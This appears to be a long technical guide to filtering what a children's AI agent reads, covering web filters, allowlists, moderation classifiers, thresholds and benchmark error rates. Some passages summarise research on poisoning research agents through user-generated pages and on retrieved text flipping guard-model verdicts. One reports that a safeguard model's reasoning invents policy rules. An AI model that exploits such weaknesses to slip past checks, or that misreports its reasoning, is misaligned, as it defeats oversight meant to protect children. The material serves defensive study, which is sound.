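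The Markup's *Frustrated by School Web Filters, One Teenager Created His Own* describes Safe Kids, an alternative filter that uses an AI model to judge a page in context instead of blocking a category or keyword. An EFF researcher praised its privacy, open code and context-specific blocking. The article gives no error rates, and no school had bought the filter at the time.

### Do filters reduce what children see?

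A filter can block most pornographic sites in a test and still make little difference to whether children see sexual material. Przybylski and Nash studied this using two surveys in their 2018 paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*. The first survey, from 2010, covered 13,176 pairs of children and caregivers in Europe. In homes without a filter, 23% of the children had seen sexual images or video online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with one. If the filters caused the whole difference, about 15 households would need a filter to prevent one more child from seeing such material. Przybylski and Nash had set the threshold for a practical benefit at fewer than ten households.

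Age, rather than the filters, probably explains some of the difference. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds were much less likely to have seen sexual material (7.5%, compared with 35.4% of 16-year-olds).

The second survey covered 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, and Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. About 39% had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their home had a filter. Teenagers in filtered homes were more likely to have seen violent pornography, at 14% against 7%. Some parents may turn on a filter after finding a problem, so this difference isn't good evidence that filters do harm. Przybylski and Nash call for randomised trials, which could separate the two explanations.

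The study measured what teenagers saw anywhere, including on friends' phones, not how accurately the filters worked. A curated AI has the same limitation as a filter, because even a perfect source set controls only what one agent reads, and the child can still use another device.

Newer evidence is mostly opinions and reports. In *Parents’ Survey*, Chestnut (2025) analysed answers from 1,001 US parents who use filters. The analysis was for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours further legal measures against online pornography. Seventeen percent of the parents said their child had come across pornography by accident while the filter was on. The true share may be higher, because parents can't report incidents they never found out about. Fifty-six percent said that filters block legitimate medical information. Yet 51% said their software works all the time, which suggests that many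 parents' overall impressions are unreliable.

There is even less evidence on YouTube Kids, YouTube's filtered service for children. Al-Rajab, Loucif and colleagues (2026) state in *AI-Driven Content Filtering and Access Management Systems* that unsuitable videos can still get through. They propose a browser extension that uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to analyse each video's transcript. This would help with unsuitable speech, but a transcript doesn't show what appears on screen.

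In the Kaiser study, researchers classified each site themselves and then checked whether the filter had blocked it. None of these surveys replaces that test, so a designer who wants current error rates will probably have to run one like it.

### Why approving a site does not approve each page

A reviewer who approves a site has usually read a few of its pages, while the agent may open any of them. Unsuitable text can appear on an approved site in several ways:

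- **Comments and user-edited text.** A good article can have an abusive comment thread below it, and anyone can edit a page on an open encyclopedia.
- **Adult subjects.** A general encyclopedia covers sexual practices, methods of execution and serial killers in the same sober tone as volcanoes. An entry can be accurate and still be wrong for a seven-year-old.
- **Advertisements and embedded material.** These often come from another company's server, so the site's editors may never have seen them. fragFINN checks such outside domains separately before adding them to its list.
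- **Expired domains.** If a site's owner stops paying for the address, someone else can buy it and publish anything there. The allowlist will still contain the address.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open research agents on 176 questions about subjects such as finance, medicine and consumer products. User-written pages, which in this study include Reddit and Wikipedia, made up between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved. Text that strangers post on reputable sites can mislead these agents. Removing all user-written pages solved that problem but made the reports worse, so a designer who bans them should expect to lose some good answers. Children's questions may depend on these pages more or less than the study's questions did.

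Blocking whole sites also blocks useful material. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools leaves teachers in the lurch too* (2024) describes a class that could not read Emily Dickinson's letters because the district blocked archive.org, a library of 44 million digitised books and texts. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that a Spanish teacher's lesson on newscasts failed because the filter blocked the entire site of the broadcaster Telemundo.

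An allowlist can approve parts of a site instead of the whole site, such as an encyclopedia's science and history sections or one collection from a digital library. The software that fetches a page can remove comments and advertisements before passing the text to the model. Reviewers can also recheck who owns each domain when its registration comes up for renewal. These steps take more work than keeping a list of domain names, and they don't catch pages that change after approval. Catching those changes requires checking each page when the agent reads it.

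### A procedure for choosing

A designer can compare the four source sets by testing them on the same questions. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Questions collected from children are a better guide to what the agent should read than adults' guesses, because adults tend to think of homework. For example, a school could gather 200 questions from children aged 9 to 11, with their parents' consent and without names. An anonymous question box helps, since children may not ask about friends, bodies or worries in front of a teacher.

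The coverage test has the agent answer all 200 questions with each source set. Two teachers mark an answer as good if it is correct, a child could understand it, and the pages the agent read support it. The last condition matters because a model can often answer from its training, which would make a source set look more complete than it is. For a question that calls for an adult's help, a good referral counts as a good answer.

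People then take a random sample of 500 pages that the agent read from each set and check them against the content policy. At two minutes a page, this takes about 17 hours per set. If a set is a small fixed library, they can check every page instead. If a classifier screens pages first, the sample should include only pages that passed, because only those reach the model.

**Compare the gain with the added risk.** Suppose the agent reads four pages for each question. For every 1,000 questions, the results might be:

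| Source set | Good answers | Unsuitable pages in the sample of 500 | Unsuitable pages read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowlist | 650 | 2 | 16 |
| Filtered search index | 820 | 6 | 48 |
| Open web with page checks | 860 | 9 | 72 |

Moving from the library to the allowlist adds 200 good answers and 16 unsuitable pages, or about 12 good answers per unsuitable page. Moving on to filtered search adds about five good answers per unsuitable page, and opening the whole web adds fewer than two. On these numbers, opening the whole web looks like a poor choice for ten-year-olds. Whether to allow filtered search depends on what the six unsuitable pages in its sample were. If they were gory history articles that the agent could simplify, many schools would accept them, but a single page of self-harm instructions might rule out filtered search.

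The samples are also too small to give precise rates. Two unsuitable pages in 500 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%, and six in 500 with about 0.4% to 2.6%. These ranges overlap, so the school should review more pages before concluding that the allowlist is safer. Even if a sample of 500 contained no unsuitable pages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The library's figure of zero is reliable only if people have read the whole collection.

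Adding pages on the topics the agent failed to answer may be easier than widening the whole source set. The allowlist failed on 70 of the 200 questions. If 28 of these were about friendships, family or health, the school could add a few dozen pages from children's helplines and health services and run the test again. If that fixed 20 of them, coverage would rise from 65% to 75%, and a person would have read every added page. For the rest, the agent can say that it has no suitable source and suggest asking an adult. The school can then widen access for particular subjects, such as sports results, without opening the rest of the web.

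## How a moderation classifier works and how to set its threshold

Most moderation classifiers give each page's text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any page that scores above a threshold. The classifier's developers determine what the score measures, but the designer of the children's product chooses the threshold. That choice sets the balance between missing bad pages and blocking good ones.

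### From text to verdict

Five kinds of checker are in common use, and they can give quite different results for the same encyclopedia sentence, "The court had three women burned as witches".

A keyword list needs no training. A person writes the list, and a program checks each word of a text against it. If "burned" is on the list, the program blocks any text that contains it, including a recipe that mentions burned sugar. A designer can write a stricter list for younger children, but no list can separate a history lesson from a threat that uses the same words. OpenAI considers such rules good for clear-cut cases but weak on satire and coded language.

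A toxicity scorer learns from examples that people have rated. The best-known scorer is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Between 3 and 10 people rated each comment in its training data, according to ModsysML, a software project that reproduces Jigsaw's documentation. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its label was 0.6. Training adjusts a language model until its outputs come close to the labels. To score a new text, the program splits it into words and pieces of words. The model turns these into a list of numbers representing the whole text, and a final layer reduces the list to a single score.

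Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. By that definition, the witch sentence should score low, but so should a calm, detailed description of torture. The service also scores threats, profanity and sexually explicit text, but it cannot account for the reader's age. Its developers advise against using it to moderate automatically because Conversation AI, the research project behind it, found that the models make too many errors.

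A category service returns several scores. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint has 13 categories covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags the first category but not the second. Its labels come from de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic text, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

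The category definitions suit children only in part. "Violence" includes any depiction of death, so a flag on the witch sentence would be correct by OpenAI's definition but wrong for a ten-year-old's homework. "Sexual" makes an exception for sex education, as a children's policy should. No category covers gambling or ordinary swearing. Designers can't tell the service how old the reader is, and "sexual/minors" refers to a child in the content. They can still act on the categories by age, for example by blocking graphic violence for everyone and other violence only for the youngest. For an image sent without text, the service returns a score of 0 for hate, harassment and other categories that it can't judge in images, and a system that doesn't account for this will treat the score as a clean result.

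Guard models work more like chatbots. The system puts the text into a prompt with a list of hazard categories, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe", often naming the category. The probability the model gives the word "unsafe" can serve as the score. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced Meta's version of this design. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a model that labels harmful questions, harmful answers and refusals, so an operator can also use it to count how often the answering model refuses to answer children. Nvidia's Aegis has a "needs caution" label, which its defensive version treats as unsafe and its permissive version treats as safe.

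A designer can edit the categories in a guard model's prompt or add the reader's age, but the model may not follow the change because it was trained on examples labelled using its maker's definitions. The newer Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian also come with fixed categories.

### Models that read the policy

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the designer's policy and a text, reasons about how the rules apply, and returns a label in the format the policy specifies. The policy can state the child's age and what is acceptable at that age, so this is the only one of the five designs that can apply a new rule for ten-year-olds without new training or a new word list. If the policy allows factual accounts of historical violence, the model should let the witch sentence through.

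OpenAI's policies for teenagers, published in March 2026, are ready-made prompts for this model. Besides roleplay, they cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and age-restricted goods. The *Teen Safety Policy Pack* includes test examples for each policy, and developers should rerun these examples whenever they edit the prompt. A designer still has to write the versions for ages six and ten.

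A model that can read a policy may still apply it incorrectly. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labelled a text correctly under every policy in the prompt only 46.3% of the time, and the smaller one 43.6%. One wrong label made the whole answer count as wrong, so these figures can't be compared with ordinary accuracy. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models. The models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy, so a plausible explanation in the log doesn't prove that the model applied the right rule.

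Models have particular trouble applying a policy when some of its rules are exceptions to others. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which of a policy's rules each one broke. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model identified exactly the right set in 39% of cases. With about 29 rules, some of them exceptions to others, its score fell to 2%. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, fell from 54% to 35%. But when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the context relevant to it, gpt-oss-safeguard reached 42% on the policies with exceptions.

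A children's policy is full of exceptions, such as allowing a massacre in a history article but not in a horror story. It is therefore sensible to ask several short questions about a page, each with its own exceptions, even though this takes more computation. In the study, models also sometimes treated a statement as endorsed when the text only reported or denied it, a common mistake that matters for history and news.

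### When the provider changes or closes the tool

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the Discourse forum software, one operator noticed the closure only while turning off the plugin. Another said their community had no other toxicity tool.

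Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes, which is harder to notice than a closure. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The new version may have been more accurate, but a product that kept its old threshold would have blocked about half as many of these texts without its staff changing anything. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a whole web page would have been scored only on its opening lines. Jigsaw left this limit out of its published documentation.

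The replacements solve only some of these problems. Detoxify, an open tool, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, so their makers can't withdraw or alter a copy that a designer already runs, but the designer has to keep track of changes to the prompt. OpenAI's endpoint is free and closed, as Perspective was. Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" can change, and OpenAI warns that upgrades may force developers to recalibrate their thresholds. OpenAI also names a dated version, which may prevent silent changes for developers who can request it, but only while the company keeps it running.

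A closed service can also be harder to test independently. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, point out that developers can't compute some standard measures for services that return no probability scores. The best protection is a few hundred pages that people have labelled under the product's own policy. The designer can test any new version or replacement on these pages before children use it. The designer should also log the model version and threshold with each verdict.

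Outside services also fail for a few seconds at a time, and some texts never get a score. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* lets a comment through unchecked if Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to answer. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), 17,384 tweets got no score because they contained no text or were in an unsupported language. In a product for children, the agent shouldn't read a page that has no score.

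### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent's searches return 10,000 pages, of which 1% are unsuitable, and a classifier catches 90% of the unsuitable pages but wrongly blocks 5% of the suitable ones. The 90% figure is optimistic for conversations with young people.

| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Suitable pages | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All pages | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

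The classifier blocks 90 of the 100 unsuitable pages, a recall of 90%, and 495 of the 9,900 suitable ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is only about 15%, because 90 of the 585 blocked pages were unsuitable. Most of the blocks are mistakes because suitable pages outnumber unsuitable ones 99 to 1.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The classifier labels about 95% of the pages correctly, while a program that approved every page would label about 99% correctly.

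Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In this example it is 0.26. If half of the 10,000 pages had been unsuitable, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Test sets for guard models usually contain far more harmful material than ordinary browsing does, so even when a model has a published F1 of 0.9, most of the pages it blocks in a product can be good ones.

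For the child, the 9,415 approved pages matter most. Ten of them, or about 0.11%, are unsuitable, down from 1% without the classifier. If pages are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 approved pages is unsuitable is 1 − (1 − 0.00106)²⁰, or about 2%. Over 1,000 pages it is 65%. An agent that reads four pages per question would reach 1,000 after 250 questions, which a keen user could ask in a few months. Real pages aren't independent, since unsuitable ones cluster around certain subjects, so the risk is lower than these figures suggest for a child who asks only about volcanoes and higher for one who asks about wars.

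If an allowlist reduces the share of unsuitable pages to 0.1%, the same classifier catches nine of the ten bad pages and wrongly blocks about 500 good ones, so its precision falls below 2%. With a good allowlist, almost every block will be a mistake, and the designer can set a more permissive threshold.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier block more content, both harmful and harmless. The middle row below is the worked example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

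| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Bad pages missed | Good pages blocked | Precision | Chance of a bad page in 20 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 1% | 30 | 99 | 41% | 6% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 20% | 3 | 1,980 | 5% | 0.8% | 32% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 20 more bad pages and 396 more good ones, or about 20 good pages for each bad one. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks about 212 more good pages for each additional bad one. The ratio rises because the last few bad pages get scores closest to those of good pages.

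The top row has the highest F1, 0.52, but its threshold misses three times as many bad pages as the middle row's. A developer who chose the threshold by F1 alone would therefore let the most bad pages through to children.

A precision-recall curve shows the full trade-off by plotting precision against recall at every threshold. The area under the curve summarises the classifier's performance in one number, with a maximum of 1. For its moderation model, OpenAI reports areas of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The last figure may mean the model is weak where a children's policy should be strict. It could also partly reflect how rare such instructions were in the test, because a classifier that guesses at random gets an area equal to the share of bad items.

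The default threshold is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, whereas developers commonly use 0.5. The best threshold may be different for English and for children's pages. A designer should therefore choose one by plotting F1 against the threshold on their own labelled pages.

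Some checkers leave little room to adjust the threshold. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na required a false positive rate of only 1%, the model's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. The model also took about ten seconds per verdict, compared with 68 milliseconds for Na's own classifier, which doesn't write out any reasoning. Na tested only one reasoning model and has a competing product, but the result is still a good reason to ask for the distribution of scores before buying such a checker.

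### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so about 90% of the pages that score 0.9 should be unsuitable. Researchers measure calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Accurate classifiers can still have poorly calibrated confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested but gave less reliable confidence scores than the paper's own model. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence. These errors are the most dangerous in a children's product, because no reasonable threshold will catch them and a system that escalates only low-confidence verdicts will miss them.

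Calibration also depends on the base rate. Perspective's documentation encourages moderators to read a score of 0.9 as meaning that nine out of ten people would find a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, and the scores don't correspond to agreement among raters, severity or how common toxic comments are. If a score is accurate on such a set, 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the text is bad. Among pages of which only 1% are bad, the same score means odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A designer can correct for this, but needs an estimate of the share of unsuitable pages in the agent's search results.

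### Adding a second checker

A second classifier can catch some of the ten missed pages. Suppose it also has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the system blocks a page if either classifier flags it. If their errors are independent, the second classifier misses only one of those ten pages, so 1% of bad pages get through. If it misses half of the ten, 5% get through, which is half as many as with one classifier but five times as many as if the errors were independent.

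Two classifiers' errors are rarely independent, because both may have been trained on the same public data and an oddly worded page can cause errors in both. Measuring the overlap requires running them on the same labelled pages and counting the misses they share. A human-made allowlist and a classifier are likely to share fewer errors than two guard models, because they use different criteria.

If the two classifiers' errors are independent, blocking a page when either one flags it also wrongly blocks more good pages, 965 instead of 495. Blocking a page only when both flag it would wrongly block about 25, but would catch only 81 of the 100 bad pages.

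Running the checkers in sequence is a useful compromise. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its slower reasoning model examines. In the example, a fast classifier with the threshold at 0.2 would send 2,077 of the 10,000 pages to the second stage. At ten seconds each, these would take about six hours of computing, compared with 28 for all the pages. If the second model then confirms 90% of the bad pages it receives and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones, the sequence catches 87 bad pages and blocks 99 good ones. The single classifier at 0.8 also blocked 99 good pages but caught only 70 bad ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the second model receives the good pages that look most suspicious. It also can't recover the three bad pages that the first stage let through, so the first stage needs high recall.

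A system can also decide the clear cases itself and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. When Na's classifier referred the half of cases it was least sure about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest. Half of all cases is far too many for a parent to review. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a model that could decide about three quarters of cases after training to improve its calibration, compared with two fifths without it, which would still leave a quarter to refer. If nobody is available to review an uncertain page, the agent should skip it and use another.

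### Weighing the two errors at different ages

A designer can choose a threshold by deciding how many wrongly blocked pages, *r*, are as bad as one unsuitable page that gets through. If a page has probability *p* of being unsuitable, the expected harm from allowing it is *p* × *r*, and the expected harm from blocking it is 1 − *p*. Blocking is better when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated score therefore treats the two errors as equally bad. If one miss is as bad as 20 wrong blocks, the threshold should be about 0.05.

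If the scores are uncalibrated, the designer can use the table of thresholds instead. The 0.8 threshold is best when *r* is below about 20, 0.5 is best between 20 and 212, and 0.2 is best above that. For gory pages, a designer might set *r* to 300 for a six-year-old, 100 for a ten-year-old and 10 for a fifteen-year-old, which gives thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. No study has established these values of *r*, but writing them down lets parents and teachers argue about them, which is hard to do with a threshold alone.

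The right value of *r* depends on the subject as much as the child's age. It should be high for self-harm instructions at every age, but low for contraception when the child is fifteen. Each category therefore needs its own threshold, which requires a classifier that returns a separate score for each one.

Wrongly blocked pages are also less of a problem for an agent than for a person with a browser, as long as the errors are scattered across subjects. If the classifier blocks one good article on volcanoes, the agent can read another. But if it blocks most pages that contain the word "gay", the agent has little left to read on that subject. A classifier with an average false positive rate of 5% can have a rate of 60% on one subject, so the designer should measure the rate for each subject before lowering any threshold.

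Changing the threshold with age can't replace changing the definition of what to block. OpenAI's scores, for example, measure the model's confidence that a page belongs in a category, not how severe the page is. A battle scene in a children's novel can score 0.95 for violence because it is obviously violent, while a more severe but ambiguous page can score 0.6. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.8 for teenagers, the system will admit the more severe page and still block the battle scene. The designer should account for age in the policy or the choice of categories, then set the threshold according to how bad it would be to wrongly block or wrongly admit a page for a child of that age.

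## How often moderation classifiers fail on material that matters for children

The 10,000-page example assumed 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. In the most detailed test on conversations between young people and AI, none of the five general-purpose classifiers caught half of the risky material under its maker's own categories. A model trained for the task caught 89% but also flagged about a fifth of the harmless material.

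### The YouthSafe test

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 12,449 conversation snippets, each a single exchange, such as a teenager's message and the AI's reply. Of these, 3,999 came from fifteen Americans, eleven aged 13 to 17 and four aged 18 to 21, who exported their chats from services such as ChatGPT and Character.ai and chose which ones to share. Three researchers labelled these 3,999 snippets using a list of 91 risks and found 918 (23%) risky. They each labelled the first 15% independently, and their agreement on whether a snippet was risky scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

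Language models wrote the other 8,450 snippets. GPT-4o invented scenarios for each risk, and DeepSeek R1 turned them into dialogues. Three models then voted on whether each snippet showed the intended risk. Human reviewers checked 1,720 of the votes and mostly agreed with them.

The test set has 2,921 snippets, 797 real and 2,124 synthetic. Yu and colleagues ran each classifier with its maker's categories and, where the classifier accepted custom categories, again with the team's own. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

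| Classifier | Recall, maker's categories | Recall, Yu and colleagues' categories | Precision, maker's categories | False positive rate, maker's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.6% | n/a | 91% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 8% | 93% | 1% |
| Perspective | 23% | n/a | 70% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 44% | 91% | 6% |
| Aegis (defensive version) | 45% | 66% | 86% | 12% |
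| YouthSafe | 89% | 89% | 88% | 21% |

Perspective flagged 23% of the risky snippets and 17% of the harmless ones, so its flags did little to distinguish between them. Saha and colleagues summarise this study as showing that the best existing system missed one risky interaction in three. That figure is for Aegis with the researchers' categories, and it missed more than half with its maker's categories.

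Some of the low recall comes from the threshold. WildGuard's recall was four times as high as Llama Guard 3's, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was 0.86 for WildGuard and 0.81 for Llama Guard 3. Random guessing would get 0.63 on this test. Llama Guard 3 therefore ranked risky snippets above harmless ones fairly well, but its threshold let most of the risky ones through.

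The definition of "risky" explains more of the gap. In one snippet that YouthSafe missed, a young person says they hope to marry a girl, and an AI character replies that with enough effort they might. Yu and colleagues labelled this as undue influence. OpenAI's service has no such category, and many parents would let the remark pass. The gap was smaller for abusive language, where the general classifiers missed 30% to 75%. It was much larger for misinformation and bad advice, where OpenAI's service missed 99% and YouthSafe missed 4%.

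A narrow definition of harm doesn't explain all the misses. In the category that combines self-harm, grooming and mental health, OpenAI's service, Perspective and Llama Guard 3 each missed over 84% of the risky snippets. Aegis missed 25% and YouthSafe 12%. YouthSafe was worse at identifying the type of risk, and assigned only 59% of these snippets to the correct category. A system that alerts an adult about self-harm but only blocks profanity would therefore sometimes take the wrong action even when it correctly flagged a snippet as risky.

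### Limits of the YouthSafe figures

The test's snippets are short chats, often with an AI character. Many of the risks concern the relationship between the AI and the user, such as emotional dependence, a risk that doesn't arise with an encyclopedia article. The test therefore doesn't measure how well any of these models would screen web pages. The figures are better evidence about checks on questions and answers, though they don't cover children under 13.

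Risky snippets made up 63% of the test set but only 23% of the real chats, and the higher share raises measured precision. If YouthSafe kept the same error rates on 10,000 pages, 100 of them unsuitable, it would block about 89 unsuitable pages and 2,100 suitable ones, a precision of 4%.

YouthSafe also had an advantage over the systems it was compared with, because its training data came from the same volunteers and the same text-generating process as the test data. Yu and colleagues state that the training set included all 8,450 synthetic snippets, which would mean the model was trained on most of the test data. This is probably a mistake, since the training set's total size matches a split with no overlap. But even a test with no overlap doesn't show how the model would perform on conversations from other children.

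### Tests of newer guard models

The models that Yu and colleagues compared are now old. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, tested Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard on three sets of questions about safety in education. They published only F1 scores:

| Test | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | EGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGB | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| SCLE | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| EMS | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

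The researchers built EGS themselves and trained it on data from the same collection as the EMS test. Qwen3Guard scored higher than Llama Guard 4 on two tests and lower on the third, so neither is a safe default. Without separate recall figures, it isn't clear how much harmful material either one missed.

On XSTest, a general test for excessive refusal of harmless questions, EGS scored 0.90 and Qwen3Guard 0.95. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to a deliberately stricter policy for schools, which leads EGS to intercept some historical or mature questions that XSTest counts as acceptable. The policy may be reasonable, but a ten-year-old whose question about witch trials is intercepted could think the system made a mistake.

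*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) found that three older versions of Llama Guard caught between 48% and 51% of unsafe prompts about education. The test had only 65 unsafe prompts, so the difference between the best and worst model is about two prompts. Most of the prompts were about cheating, which Llama Guard's makers did not train it to detect. Two of the models did not flag a request for a way to cheat in a maths test.

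Adding cheating to the list of categories raised recall for some models in the YouthSafe test, but barely affected Llama Guard 3. *TRACE* (2026), which compares guard models, lists Nvidia's NemotronGuard as supporting custom categories, but not Llama Guard 4.

### Web pages that discuss harm

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to a page check. The Microsoft researchers wanted to remove harmful pages from language models' training data. Two experts labelled 491 web pages as safe, "topical" or "toxic". A topical page discusses a harm neutrally, for example in a news report or a guide to recovering from an eating disorder. A toxic page promotes the harm or gives instructions for it.

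Perspective caught 51% of the toxic pages with a precision of 80%, even though the researchers split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. GPT-4o, with a detailed prompt explaining the policy, caught 79% with a precision of 87%. These pages were harder to classify than average because the researchers picked them from about 50,000 candidates that a first screening had linked to one of the harms.

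GPT-4o caught 87% of toxic sexual pages but only 61% of toxic pages about hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to news pages that report a hateful statement or violent incident without endorsing it. Pages used for history homework would cause the same confusion. Judging from its precision and recall on self-harm, GPT-4o caught ten of the twelve toxic pages and wrongly flagged about seven others. If those seven included advice on recovery, the filter would block pages that a distressed teenager needs.

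Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in large web collections are toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% are topical. They judged toxicity with AI training in mind, so a policy for six-year-olds would exclude more pages. A search engine's filter should remove some of these pages before the agent sees them.

The prompt, which Mendu and colleagues had tuned for GPT-4o, also worked much less well on other models. Recall fell to 55% with Gemini 2 Flash and to 23% with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

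### Adding harmless text can change a verdict

An agent's prompt often combines the child's question with several retrieved passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a guard model receives this combined text.

The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions from existing tests and retrieved five related Wikipedia passages for each. Five guards classified every question with and without the passages: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are general models prompted to act as guards. The passages did not make the questions any less harmful, so each guard's classification should have stayed the same.

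The guards' verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases on average, from 3% for the guard that changed least to 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. In a second experiment, eight language models wrote 54,179 answers, and the guards judged each answer first with only the question, then with the question and its passages. These verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases. Of 150 changes checked by hand, 64% were from right to wrong.

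A single added passage caused most of the effect, and adding more text made little difference. Random passages also changed verdicts, though usually less often than relevant ones.

On 1,569 harmless questions, the passages changed about 14% of the guards' verdicts, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. Wikipedia text apparently made the guards more likely to answer "safe", which corrected some false alarms on harmless questions but also made them miss some harmful ones. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informational text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated.

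Neither of the two fixes tested worked well. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts that changed by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. The smaller model ran out of space before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. When told to ignore retrieved passages, all five guards changed fewer verdicts on answers, and three changed fewer on questions. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions went from right to wrong.

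The guards in the study did not judge the passages themselves, so its figures aren't error rates for a page check, but they are a good reason to keep the checks separate. The question check should receive only the question, and the answer check should receive the question and answer without the retrieved pages. A page check should first judge the page alone, because a harmless homework question beside it might make the page look safer.

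Some pages, like the article on counting calories, are unsuitable only because of what the child has said. A second, narrower check can handle these by assessing whether the page is suitable for a child who has mentioned skipping meals. The system should block the page if either check flags it, so that the added context can only make the decision stricter. No study has tested this arrangement on children's pages, and it would roughly double the cost.

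### Identity terms, dialect and other languages

Classifiers can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains how this happened with Jigsaw's Perspective. Most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate those words with toxicity. Jigsaw gave harmless examples more weight, but a later audit found similar results.

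Dialect causes a similar problem. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

The problem with identity terms has persisted through several generations of classifiers. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They blocked too much material about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, including reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate. They also missed hate that used no obvious slur, especially against LGBTQ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

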